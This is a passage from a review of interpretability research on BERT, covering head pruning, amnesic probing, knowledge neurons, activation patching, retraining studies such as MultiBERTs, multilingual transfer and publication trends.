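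The parts that survived pruning varied between runs on the same task. Agreement between runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the surviving parts did not hold the linguistic knowledge the task required, because much the same parts should then have survived in every run. Most heads had such low importance scores that pruning could have removed any of them with about equal success.

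Prasanna and colleagues also sorted the heads by the attention patterns defined by Kovaleva and colleagues. Only the heterogeneous pattern was thought likely to reflect linguistic structure. The correlation between having this pattern and surviving all five runs was 0.015, or 0.025 when they accounted for the length of the weighted vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

The two studies disagree less than these results suggest. Voita and colleagues count a head that attends to the next word as specialised, while Prasanna and colleagues class its pattern as diagonal rather than potentially linguistic. Many of BERT's important heads had diagonal patterns, and some of those heads may also track grammatical relations. The near-zero correlation is good evidence against using pruning to find BERT's linguistic heads, but weak evidence that the heads left after pruning have no linguistic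 function.

The pruned parts were still useful. Prasanna and colleagues built networks mainly from these parts, restored their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again. These networks averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as a recurrent network with ELMo vectors. A BERT of the same size with random weights averaged 0.52.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) found similar redundancy among individual weights. With 70% of its weights removed, BERT-base scored 82.6 on MNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 82.4 for the full network. The pruned network's score was the same when Chen and colleagues used only the masked language modelling task to choose which weights to keep. A small network that performs well on a task therefore does not necessarily contain the parts specific to that task.

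Later work gives some reasons for caution about treating heads as separate units. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites research in which a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) presents a simplified theoretical model with modified attention formulas. In this model, pruning can leave roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data, though no list of such features is known for language.

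### Erasing a property

Pruning an attention head removes everything the head does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead tried to remove a single property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors and leave the rest intact. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse after the removal.

They used a method from *Null It Out* (2020) called iterative nullspace projection:

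1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the remaining vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For a single direction **w** of length 1, the projection is

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**)**w**

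Suppose BERT's vectors had only two numbers, and a classifier with **w** = (0.6, 0.8) labelled a word with vector **h** as a noun when **w** · **h** was positive and as a verb when it was negative.

| | A noun | A verb |
|---|---|---|
| Vector **h** | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| **w** · **h** | 2 | −1 |
| Vector after projection | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| **w** · **h**′ | 0 | 0 |

The classifier can no longer distinguish the two words. But both vectors now lie on the same line, with the noun one unit from the origin and the verb two. If other nouns and verbs differed in the same way, a second classifier could still separate them, which is why the method repeats. In this example, a second projection would reduce every vector to (0, 0), erasing all other information about the words too.

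Erasing the 12 coarse parts of speech from BERT-base's last layer required removing 264 directions from its 768-dimensional vectors. Elazar and colleagues compared this with removing the same number of random directions. They passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. They did this both with the word visible in the input and with a mask token hiding it. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94% for visible words and 57% for hidden ones.

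| Property erased | Visible: erased | Visible: random | Hidden: erased | Hidden: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

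Erasing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by over 20 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 2.4. The loss was concentrated in small classes of grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". Something in the erased directions evidently helped BERT choose a grammatical word where the sentence needed one.

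Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe can read but the output layer does not need. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Yet erasing this information slightly improved predictions of visible words, and it lowered accuracy on hidden words by about one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure hurt predictions, though six is too few to establish a general rule.

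Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from individual layers and let the rest of the network continue. For visible words, erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points, although the pipeline claim is that BERT handles this property in early layers. For hidden words, layers 3 and 12 were the most important. A small effect in a low layer is hard to interpret, because later layers can rebuild the erased information. When part of speech was erased from any of the first seven layers, with words visible, a probe on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower.

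### Collateral damage

The directions that separate determiners from nouns probably also separate common words from rare ones and short words from long ones, so erasing part of speech may also remove some information about word frequency and length. Removing random directions is only a partial control, since random directions seldom match those along which words differ most.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the erased label back as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech and visible words, accuracy recovered to 97.3%. Adding labels to undamaged vectors also raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the recovery was essentially complete. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which means that the erasure had destroyed other information, as expected after removing 738 of the 768 directions.

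Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words. Their figures support this only weakly, because removing random directions hurt prediction nearly as much for visible words and equally for hidden ones. The evidence for coarse parts of speech is much stronger, though the retrained output layer may have learned a new way to use the label. Elazar and colleagues say that what they erase only approximates the property, and they advise caution about causal conclusions.

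Some of the damage comes from projecting too many times. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word vectors with a single projection based on the difference between group averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, with less change to the similarities between other words. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projection also shortens the vectors until they reach zero. In the two-number example, the noun's length falls from 2.2 to 1 in one step. Since BERT's output layer was trained on vectors of normal length, shortening them may by itself change the model's predictions.

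### Neurons that seem to store facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied the fully connected network in each BERT-base layer to find where BERT stores the facts it recalls in cloze tests. This network expands a token's vector to 3,072 intermediate numbers, which they call neurons, then uses those numbers as weights in a sum of learned vectors. They thought of each neuron as a detector and its learned vector as the memory it retrieves.

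For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron at the blank a score:

Attr(*w*) = *w̄* ∫₀¹ (∂P(α*w̄*) / ∂*w*) dα

Here *w̄* is the neuron's normal value and P is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin". The formula adds up the changes in P as the neuron's value rises from zero to *w̄*. If nothing else is altered directly, the result equals P(*w̄*) − P(0). For example, if setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.52, the neuron scores 0.08.

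Dai and colleagues repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of those wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They had adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five, so this figure is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Setting the most active neurons to zero instead lowered it by only 1.5%. The direction of the effect is partly a result of the method, because it selects neurons by how much they raise the right answer's probability. The effect is also modest, since a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still be the highest in the vocabulary.

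Dai and colleagues found evidence that the neurons respond to particular facts. They collected new sentences from the web and hid the answer in each. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 for a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and 1.27 for one calling it an iconic destination. Pairs of facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, but pairs with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, so some of the neurons must encode something broader than a single fact, perhaps the idea of a capital city.

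They also tried to edit facts. For each chosen neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neuron's learned vector and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Editing the chosen neurons can therefore push BERT towards another word, but the original fact may not have been stored there.

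Jingcheng Niu and colleagues made a broader objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They found that the same editing methods could change grammatical behaviour as well as facts, and called the idea of knowledge neurons an oversimplification at best. If the methods also work on grammatical agreement, success at editing "Dublin" is not specific evidence that the network stores facts. Niu and colleagues accept that these parts of the network hold complex patterns, but deny that the patterns amount to knowledge. Researchers still use the concept of knowledge neurons, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends it to models that process images and text.

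### An interpretability illusion

Another common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for a shared theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. They used "neuron" to mean each of the 768 numbers in BERT-base's final vector for the CLS token, not the neurons inside the fully connected networks that Dai and colleagues studied.

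Neuron 221 seemed to respond to different things depending on the source of the sentences. It looked easy to interpret at first, because the Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that began with a date. With novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

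Six annotators then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing which groups were random. Two annotators judged each group. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons tested, 82% of random directions in the vector space, and 14% of the groups of randomly chosen sentences. So the patterns were usually real features of the sentences, but they were not evidence that the individual neuron had a special meaning. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

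Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, where nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore likely to have something in common, but those sentences will differ from one dataset to another. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns.

Some patterns remained. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's value rose. The practical lesson is to test an interpretation on several kinds of text, which had not been done for many claims about neurons. Dai and colleagues' web sentences are only a partial test because most of their comparisons still involved sentences that mentioned the subject of the fact.

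### Copying activations between sentences

Setting a neuron to zero or projecting a vector may put the network in a state that no sentence would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to altered attention weights on similar grounds. Some researchers avoided part of this problem by inserting values that the network had computed for another sentence.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. They borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics, where researchers might use it to ask how much of a drug's effect passes through a change in blood pressure. In their work, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. For a neuron, the procedure is:

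1. Run "The nurse said that" and record the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".
2. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's value.
3. Run the nurse sentence again, but replace the neuron's value with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how much the ratio has changed.

Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for the nurse sentence and 8 for the man sentence. If giving the neuron its value from the man sentence raises the nurse sentence's ratio to 0.5, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5 / 0.2 − 1 = 1.5. The total effect of changing the word is 8 / 0.2 − 1 = 39, so this neuron accounts for a small part of it. The reverse experiment changes "nurse" to "man" but holds the neuron at its nurse value, which measures the direct effect that bypasses the neuron.

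Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Some components acted fairly independently and captured complementary aspects of the bias. As with pruning, a neuron that has little effect alone may still matter if other neurons can perform the same function.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, used swaps to test the more specific claim that BERT follows a particular procedure. Their task depends on how negation reverses an inference. "Sam bought a dog" implies "Sam bought an animal", but "Sam did not buy a dog" does not imply "Sam did not buy an animal". One procedure is to first determine whether the new word is broader or narrower than the old one, then reverse the answer if the sentence is negated.

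If BERT does this, some vector inside it should hold the result of the first step. An invented example shows how a swap can test for it:

| | Change of word | Negated? | Second sentence follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam did not buy a dog" / "Sam did not buy an animal" | To broader | Yes | No |
| "Ann saw a tree" / "Ann saw an oak" | To narrower | No | No |
| First pair with the word relation from the second | To narrower | Yes | Yes |

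The analyst runs BERT on the second pair, saves the vector at one layer and position, and inserts it at the same place while BERT processes the first pair. If that vector holds the word relation, BERT's answer should change to "follows". The correct answer to both original pairs is "does not follow", so BERT cannot get "follows" by copying either answer. The change would be hard to explain unless BERT used the vector to represent the word relation.

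BERT models trained on general inference datasets failed on negated examples of this kind, so Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on their own dataset before testing it. They concluded that the model "at least partially embeds" the theory. The swaps matched the procedure within groups of examples, but not across the whole dataset. Their conclusion is still stronger than a probe could support, because it predicts how BERT's answer will change after a swap as well as what a vector contains.

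Researchers had altered a language network's activations before these experiments. Elazar and colleagues cite a 2018 intervention on a recurrent network by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues. Swapping values between runs became a standard technique called activation patching, which later researchers used to locate facts and trace circuits in larger models.

Even when the values come from real runs, copying only some directions of a vector from one sentence to another can create a combination that neither sentence produced. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues argue that such a swap can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which the analyst would then mistake for the one the model relies on. They call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger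 and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

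## Retraining BERT: do the findings hold beyond one checkpoint?

Clark and colleagues report that head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, but they are describing a head in one checkpoint, which Google produced in one training run. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so after a second run a different head might make that link, or none might. The same doubt applies to most claims about what BERT encodes, because nearly all analysts downloaded the same few checkpoints. A finding might hold for only one checkpoint, for any model trained by BERT's recipe, or for masked language models in general.

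Researchers have to train the model again to tell these apart. They first repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute. Repeating the pretraining takes days on specialised chips for every new model.

### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their answers to individual examples also mostly matched. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on the same 526.

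The copies differed far more on HANS, the challenge set built to expose word-matching shortcuts. The table gives accuracy (in %) on pairs where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, with the single model from the original HANS study for comparison. The last two rows are sentence types in the lexical overlap category.

| Type of pair | Original study | Lowest of 100 | Average | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
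| Lexical overlap | 16 | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subsequence | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent | 16 | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Passives | – | 0 | 1 | 4 |

One of the new copies got two thirds of the subject-object swaps right, whereas the original model got none. A researcher who had trained only that copy might have reported that BERT partly understands who did what to whom, so claims about a particular construction need to be tested over many runs. The failure on passives is a much safer finding, since no copy scored above 4%. The general conclusion of the HANS study also holds, because even the best copies did badly on most of the misleading pairs.

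McCoy and colleagues suspect that many settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one training finds. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that do well on lexical overlap and the copies that fail lie in separate "basins", which are regions of possible weights with low training error and higher error between them. The copies therefore seem to have settled on different solutions rather than noisy versions of the same one.

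### Lucky seeds

Random choices can also change scores on ordinary test data, especially when the dataset is small. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. For each of the three smaller tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the output layer with 25 orders of the training data, for 625 runs per task. They did 225 runs on film reviews, the largest task. Scores in the table are out of 100.

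| Task | Two earlier published scores | Best run | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 88.0, 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| Inference (RTE) | 70.0, 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 60.6, 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 92.5, 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

The best run on the paraphrase task beat the published scores of RoBERTa and two other newer models, though BERT itself was unchanged. The standard deviations are large partly because some runs failed altogether and almost always gave the most common answer.

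The starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. On the paraphrase task, fixing the starting weights reduced the standard deviation across runs only from 6.1 points to 5.8, and fixing the data order reduced it only to 5.9. Some starting weights did well on several tasks. One set came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, although the output layer has only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

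The best scores exaggerate how much a good seed can help. A seven-point gain on RTE's small validation set is about 19 more correct answers, and it comes from the best of 625 attempts on the same examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task and separated real differences between runs from luck with the test set. Two equally good models that make different mistakes will get different scores on a small test set, but the gap would disappear on a very large one.

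| | Standard deviation on the actual test set | Estimate for an unlimited test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Most of the variation in BERT-base's scores therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set. The 15% of its runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Dodge and colleagues' results apply mainly to BERT-large, which is much less stable. The chance selection of test examples cannot explain the spread on HANS, where copies of BERT-base differed by 50 points on a category with thousands of examples.

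### Twenty-five new BERTs

All these experiments started from Google's original pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would add still more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to check. The Google team included Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who had made the pipeline claim, and Linzen, who had worked on HANS. The team pretrained BERT-base 25 times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the training text each time, and released all 25 models. They also released 140 intermediate checkpoints, 28 from each of five runs. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips.

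They then fine-tuned the models on MNLI and measured how often two models gave the same answer. On ordinary test pairs, agreement was 93.6% for models that shared their pretraining and 90.1% for models that did not. On the misleading HANS pairs, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Pretraining adds variation, as McCoy and colleagues had guessed, and it adds more on HANS than on ordinary data.

The original BERT was slightly unusual compared with the 25 new models. It scored higher than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and lower than all of them on SQuAD. After one million training steps, the number Devlin and colleagues report, the new models matched it on SQuAD but fell behind on GLUE. After two million, they matched it on GLUE and beat it on SQuAD 2.0 by between 1.9 and 2.9 points. The recipes were not identical, since the new models used a more recent copy of the training text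 and longer passages from the start. The most studied checkpoint in the field is not a typical product of its published recipe, though these differences don't show that it encodes grammar unusually.

### Resampling the runs as well as the data

Having 25 models raises a statistical problem. A result can be wrong because the analyst had unrepresentative models or because the test had unrepresentative examples, and most significance tests in the field considered only the examples. Sellam and colleagues proposed a procedure, the multi-bootstrap, that covers both. A small invented case with three pretrained models and four test examples shows how it works, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

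| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average accuracy is 6/12, or 0.50. To find out how far to trust this figure, the analyst draws three models at random, allowing repeats, and four examples in the same way. Suppose the draw gives models A, A and C and examples 1, 3, 3 and 4. Model A gets three of those four right each time it appears and model C gets one, so the new average is 7/12, or 0.58. In general, with *n* drawn models *s*ⱼ\* and *m* drawn examples *x*ᵢ\*, each new average is

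θ\* = (1/*nm*) Σⱼ Σᵢ score(*s*ⱼ\*, *x*ᵢ\*)

The analyst repeats the draw, usually 1,000 times. The spread of the results approximates the uncertainty in the original average. To test whether a change to the model helps, the analyst uses the same draws for the model with and without the change. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which the changed model does worse.

Sellam and colleagues used the procedure to retest a remedy for gender bias that Webster and colleagues had studied in 2020. The remedy is to train BERT on text in which "he" and "she" have been swapped at random, to weaken associations such as "nurse" with "she". Sellam and colleagues trained a small coreference system on each BERT's frozen vectors and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between the system's gender preference for each occupation and that occupation's gender balance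 in the United States, so a system that ignored gender would score about 0.

Before the remedy, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretrained model. After a further 50,000 training steps on the swapped text, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. Because these ranges overlap, someone who compared one untreated model with a separately pretrained treated one could easily have concluded that the remedy made things worse. Comparing each model with its own treated version shows that the remedy lowered the average score from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001) and hardly changed accuracy. The remedy therefore works for BERT's training procedure in general, at least on this test.

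A second comparison shows why both kinds of resampling matter. Pretraining 25 models from scratch on the swapped text gave an average bias of 0.192, against 0.256 for the models with extra training. Resampling only the models gives a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, but resampling the occupations as well raises it to 0.132, so the apparent advantage of pretraining from scratch may be due to the choice of occupations.

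Sellam and colleagues suggest using the same method to study whether BERT encodes syntax, facts and stereotypes, and how pruning attention heads affects it. Their own experiments do not answer those questions. The new models made it possible to recheck the findings of 2019, but the paper left most of them unsettled.

### Following the model as it learns

A downloaded checkpoint also comes from a single point in training, chosen by whoever trained the model. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a BERT variant that saves memory by using the same weights in every layer, and tested it repeatedly over one million training steps. The run took eight days on one cloud processor and cost about $700.

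ALBERT first learned to predict function words such as determiners and prepositions. Verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns followed roughly in that order. In linear probes trained on the model's eighth layer throughout the run, scores for parts of speech and phrases rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then stayed level. Scores for semantic roles peaked at about 150,000 steps and then declined slightly.

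The model learned syntax and semantics at the same time during pretraining, rather than syntax first. This does not contradict the pipeline claim, which concerns the order of layers in a finished network. Chiang and colleagues found similar patterns in BERT and in ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining task.

When fine-tuned after 250,000 steps of pretraining, ALBERT scored 80.2 on GLUE, compared with 81.5 at the end. The last three quarters of pretraining mainly helped on two tasks with large training sets, one of them MNLI. On LAMA's cloze tests of factual recall, the model's accuracy on some relations rose and fell during pretraining, and the final checkpoint was not always the best. Chiang and colleagues infer that the model forgets facts it has not seen recently, though they did not test this directly. Whatever the cause, a LAMA score depends partly on when pretraining stopped.

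### Stopping grammatical heads from forming

Most interventions on BERT change a network that has already been trained, and the network can then break for reasons unrelated to the property under study. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened during training instead, to test whether BERT needs the grammatical attention heads that Clark and colleagues had found.

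They first pretrained BERT-base three times and recorded when those heads appeared. As in the earlier study, they chose the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often it picked the right word. In every run, this accuracy rose quickly at the start of a steep fall in prediction error between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The MultiBERTs checkpoints followed a similar course. This is good evidence that BERT's recipe regularly produces grammatical heads, even if their numbers change from run to run.

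The order of events suggests that the heads make the grammatical ability possible, but both could result from something else. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight any head gives from *i* to *j*, plus the largest from *j* to *i*. A positive λ penalises the network for linking such words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs per version. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

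| Version | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Grammatical attention suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Grammatical attention encouraged | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With suppression, the sudden improvement on BLiMP never clearly happened. Chen and colleagues conclude that this type of attention is necessary for grammatical ability. The figures support a weaker claim, since the suppressed model kept 17 of the 24 points by which ordinary BERT beats guessing. They accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. Some of the loss may also come from a side effect of the penalty. It discourages every head from attending to a verb's subject and object, which are often the most useful words for predicting the verb, whether or not the network represents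 them as subject and object.

Encouraging grammatical attention made the model worse at prediction and on GLUE, and did not improve its BLiMP score. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, models with more of this attention weren't better at grammar either. A network may need some grammatical attention to begin with, but analysts can't use the amount to rank finished models.

Brief suppression at the start of training slightly improved prediction, perhaps because it gave the network time to learn something else first. The suppressed models showed a separate early improvement at about 6,000 steps, and ending the suppression during that improvement produced the worst models. The benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the sudden changes might disappear with a different architecture or training settings, so their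 suddenness is less certain than the order in which the heads and the ability appear.

### One model, 104 languages

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from English. Google also released a multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages with one shared vocabulary. Its training data didn't identify the language of each text or which sentences were translations of each other. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned the model to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in another.

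| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | 97.1 |
| Urdu | Hindi | 91.1 |
| English | Bulgarian | 87.1 |
| English | Japanese | 49.4 |

Urdu and Hindi are closely related but use different scripts, and the model tagged Hindi well without having seen a tagged word in Hindi's script. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested the model on five tasks covering 39 languages in total and found it competitive with the best published methods for this type of transfer.

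Word order seems to explain part of the failure on Japanese. Among languages that put the verb between subject and object, as English does, accuracy averaged 81.6%. It fell to 66.5% when the test language put the verb last, as Japanese does. Pires and colleagues conclude that the model can apply a familiar structure to new words but does not learn to convert one word order into another.

They also tested whether English and German have a similar geometry. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, then calculated the average difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations. When they added this difference to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time, in all but the lowest layers. So the two languages are arranged similarly in the vector space, with one shifted relative to the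 other.

Pires and colleagues suggested that word pieces common to many languages, such as numbers and web addresses, lead the model to represent those languages similarly. Testing this required new models. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) created a "Fake-English" by moving every character of English Wikipedia to a different place in the computer's character set. Fake-English keeps the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. BERT models trained on Fake-English and another language still transferred between the two, and did only very slightly worse than models trained with shared word pieces. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared pieces, and the explanation must lie in the structure of the languages or the network.

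The network's size may partly explain cross-lingual transfer. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) cites an analysis of two-language BERTs in which depth and the total number of parameters had a large effect. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) found that the lower layers of multilingual BERT align the languages and are critical for transfer, while the upper layers perform the task and matter little for transfer. This finding comes from a model with the same 12-layer design as BERT-base, so it does not show that layers have the same roles in other encoders.

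### Newer encoders

ModernBERT, released in 2024, is an encoder in the BERT tradition with an updated architecture and different training text. Repeating the 2018 recipe 25 times cannot show whether ModernBERT has the same grammatical heads or the same order of linguistic properties across its layers. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) remarks that work on which layers hold which linguistic properties has "rarely been expanded beyond BERT". One exception is Li and Subramani's study, which probed 25 models. If the remark is broadly right, few of BERTology's findings have been tested thoroughly on newer encoders.

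Some recent work still studies BERT. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses probes, clustering and attention weights to study four sentence patterns that carry meaning as a whole. BERT represents one of them, the "way" construction ("she elbowed her way through the crowd"), as clearly distinct from the others. The paper concludes that "modern LLMs" develop representations that mirror linguistic theory, although its evidence comes from BERT. To support that conclusion, researchers would need to find the same patterns in current models and in more than one training run.

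## How the field grew: publication counts, a survey and recollections

Many researchers wrote about BERT, though few retrained it. Their number is hard to estimate because BERTology had no agreed boundaries and no official list of papers. The evidence consists of a literature survey, conference records, a questionnaire and some interviews. Much of it covers all interpretability research, not just BERTology.

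### Counting the papers

Rogers and colleagues posted the first version of their survey in February 2020, sixteen months after BERT appeared. It drew on "over 40 analysis studies". The final version, which cites papers posted in August 2020, covers more than 150 studies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes work on training and compressing the model. The first version also reviewed such work, but its figure covers only studies that analysed BERT. The number of analysis papers was certainly growing, but the survey does not show how fast.

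The final version of the survey by Rogers and colleagues has a new section on pruning as a way to analyse a model, and it lists amnesic probing among the promising ways to find out which knowledge BERT uses. Interventions like these had therefore become a recognised line of work within a few months. In both versions, they say that researchers had paid much less attention to what BERT uses than to what it encodes, and they end by remarking that the stream of papers "seems to be accelerating rather than slowing down".

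The BlackboxNLP workshop slightly predates the boom. BlackboxNLP (2026) lists eight editions from 2018 to 2025. One took place alongside ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and seven alongside EMNLP, another leading conference on language processing. The first was in the autumn of BERT's release, so the organisers must have planned it with earlier networks in mind.

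ACL and EMNLP added a submission track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues counted 90 papers in the track that year and 160 in 2023, a rise of 78% (*From Insights to Actions*, 2024). No other track that existed in both years grew as fast. The table gives the total number of papers for some of the 27 tracks.

| Track | Papers |
|---|---|
| Information extraction and retrieval | 674 |
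| Machine translation and multilinguality | 594 |
| Interpretability and analysis | 477 |
| Question answering | 334 |
| Ethics | 130 |
| Syntax | 121 |
| Large language models | 83 |

Interpretability was the sixth largest track, with nearly four times as many papers as syntax. Part of the rise may be due to how tracks were classified. Mosbach and colleagues counted EMNLP's 2023 track "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability, although its name also covers research on building models.

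The track counts also start too late to show the first rush of work on BERT. Jawahar and colleagues presented their study of BERT's layers at ACL in 2019, before the track existed. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention appeared that year at NAACL, and Clark and colleagues' study of attention heads appeared at BlackboxNLP. Mosbach and colleagues did not count papers from either venue, from machine learning conferences, or from the blogs and forums where much work in mechanistic interpretability appears. The figures are good evidence that interpretability became a large and established part of language research after 2020, but they can't show how much of it was about BERT.

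### Who cites interpretability research

Mosbach and colleagues wanted to test the common criticism that interpretability papers offer little that others can act on and so have little effect on how researchers build models. They started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then used the Semantic Scholar database to find the papers that those papers cite and the papers that cite them. The resulting network had 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations.

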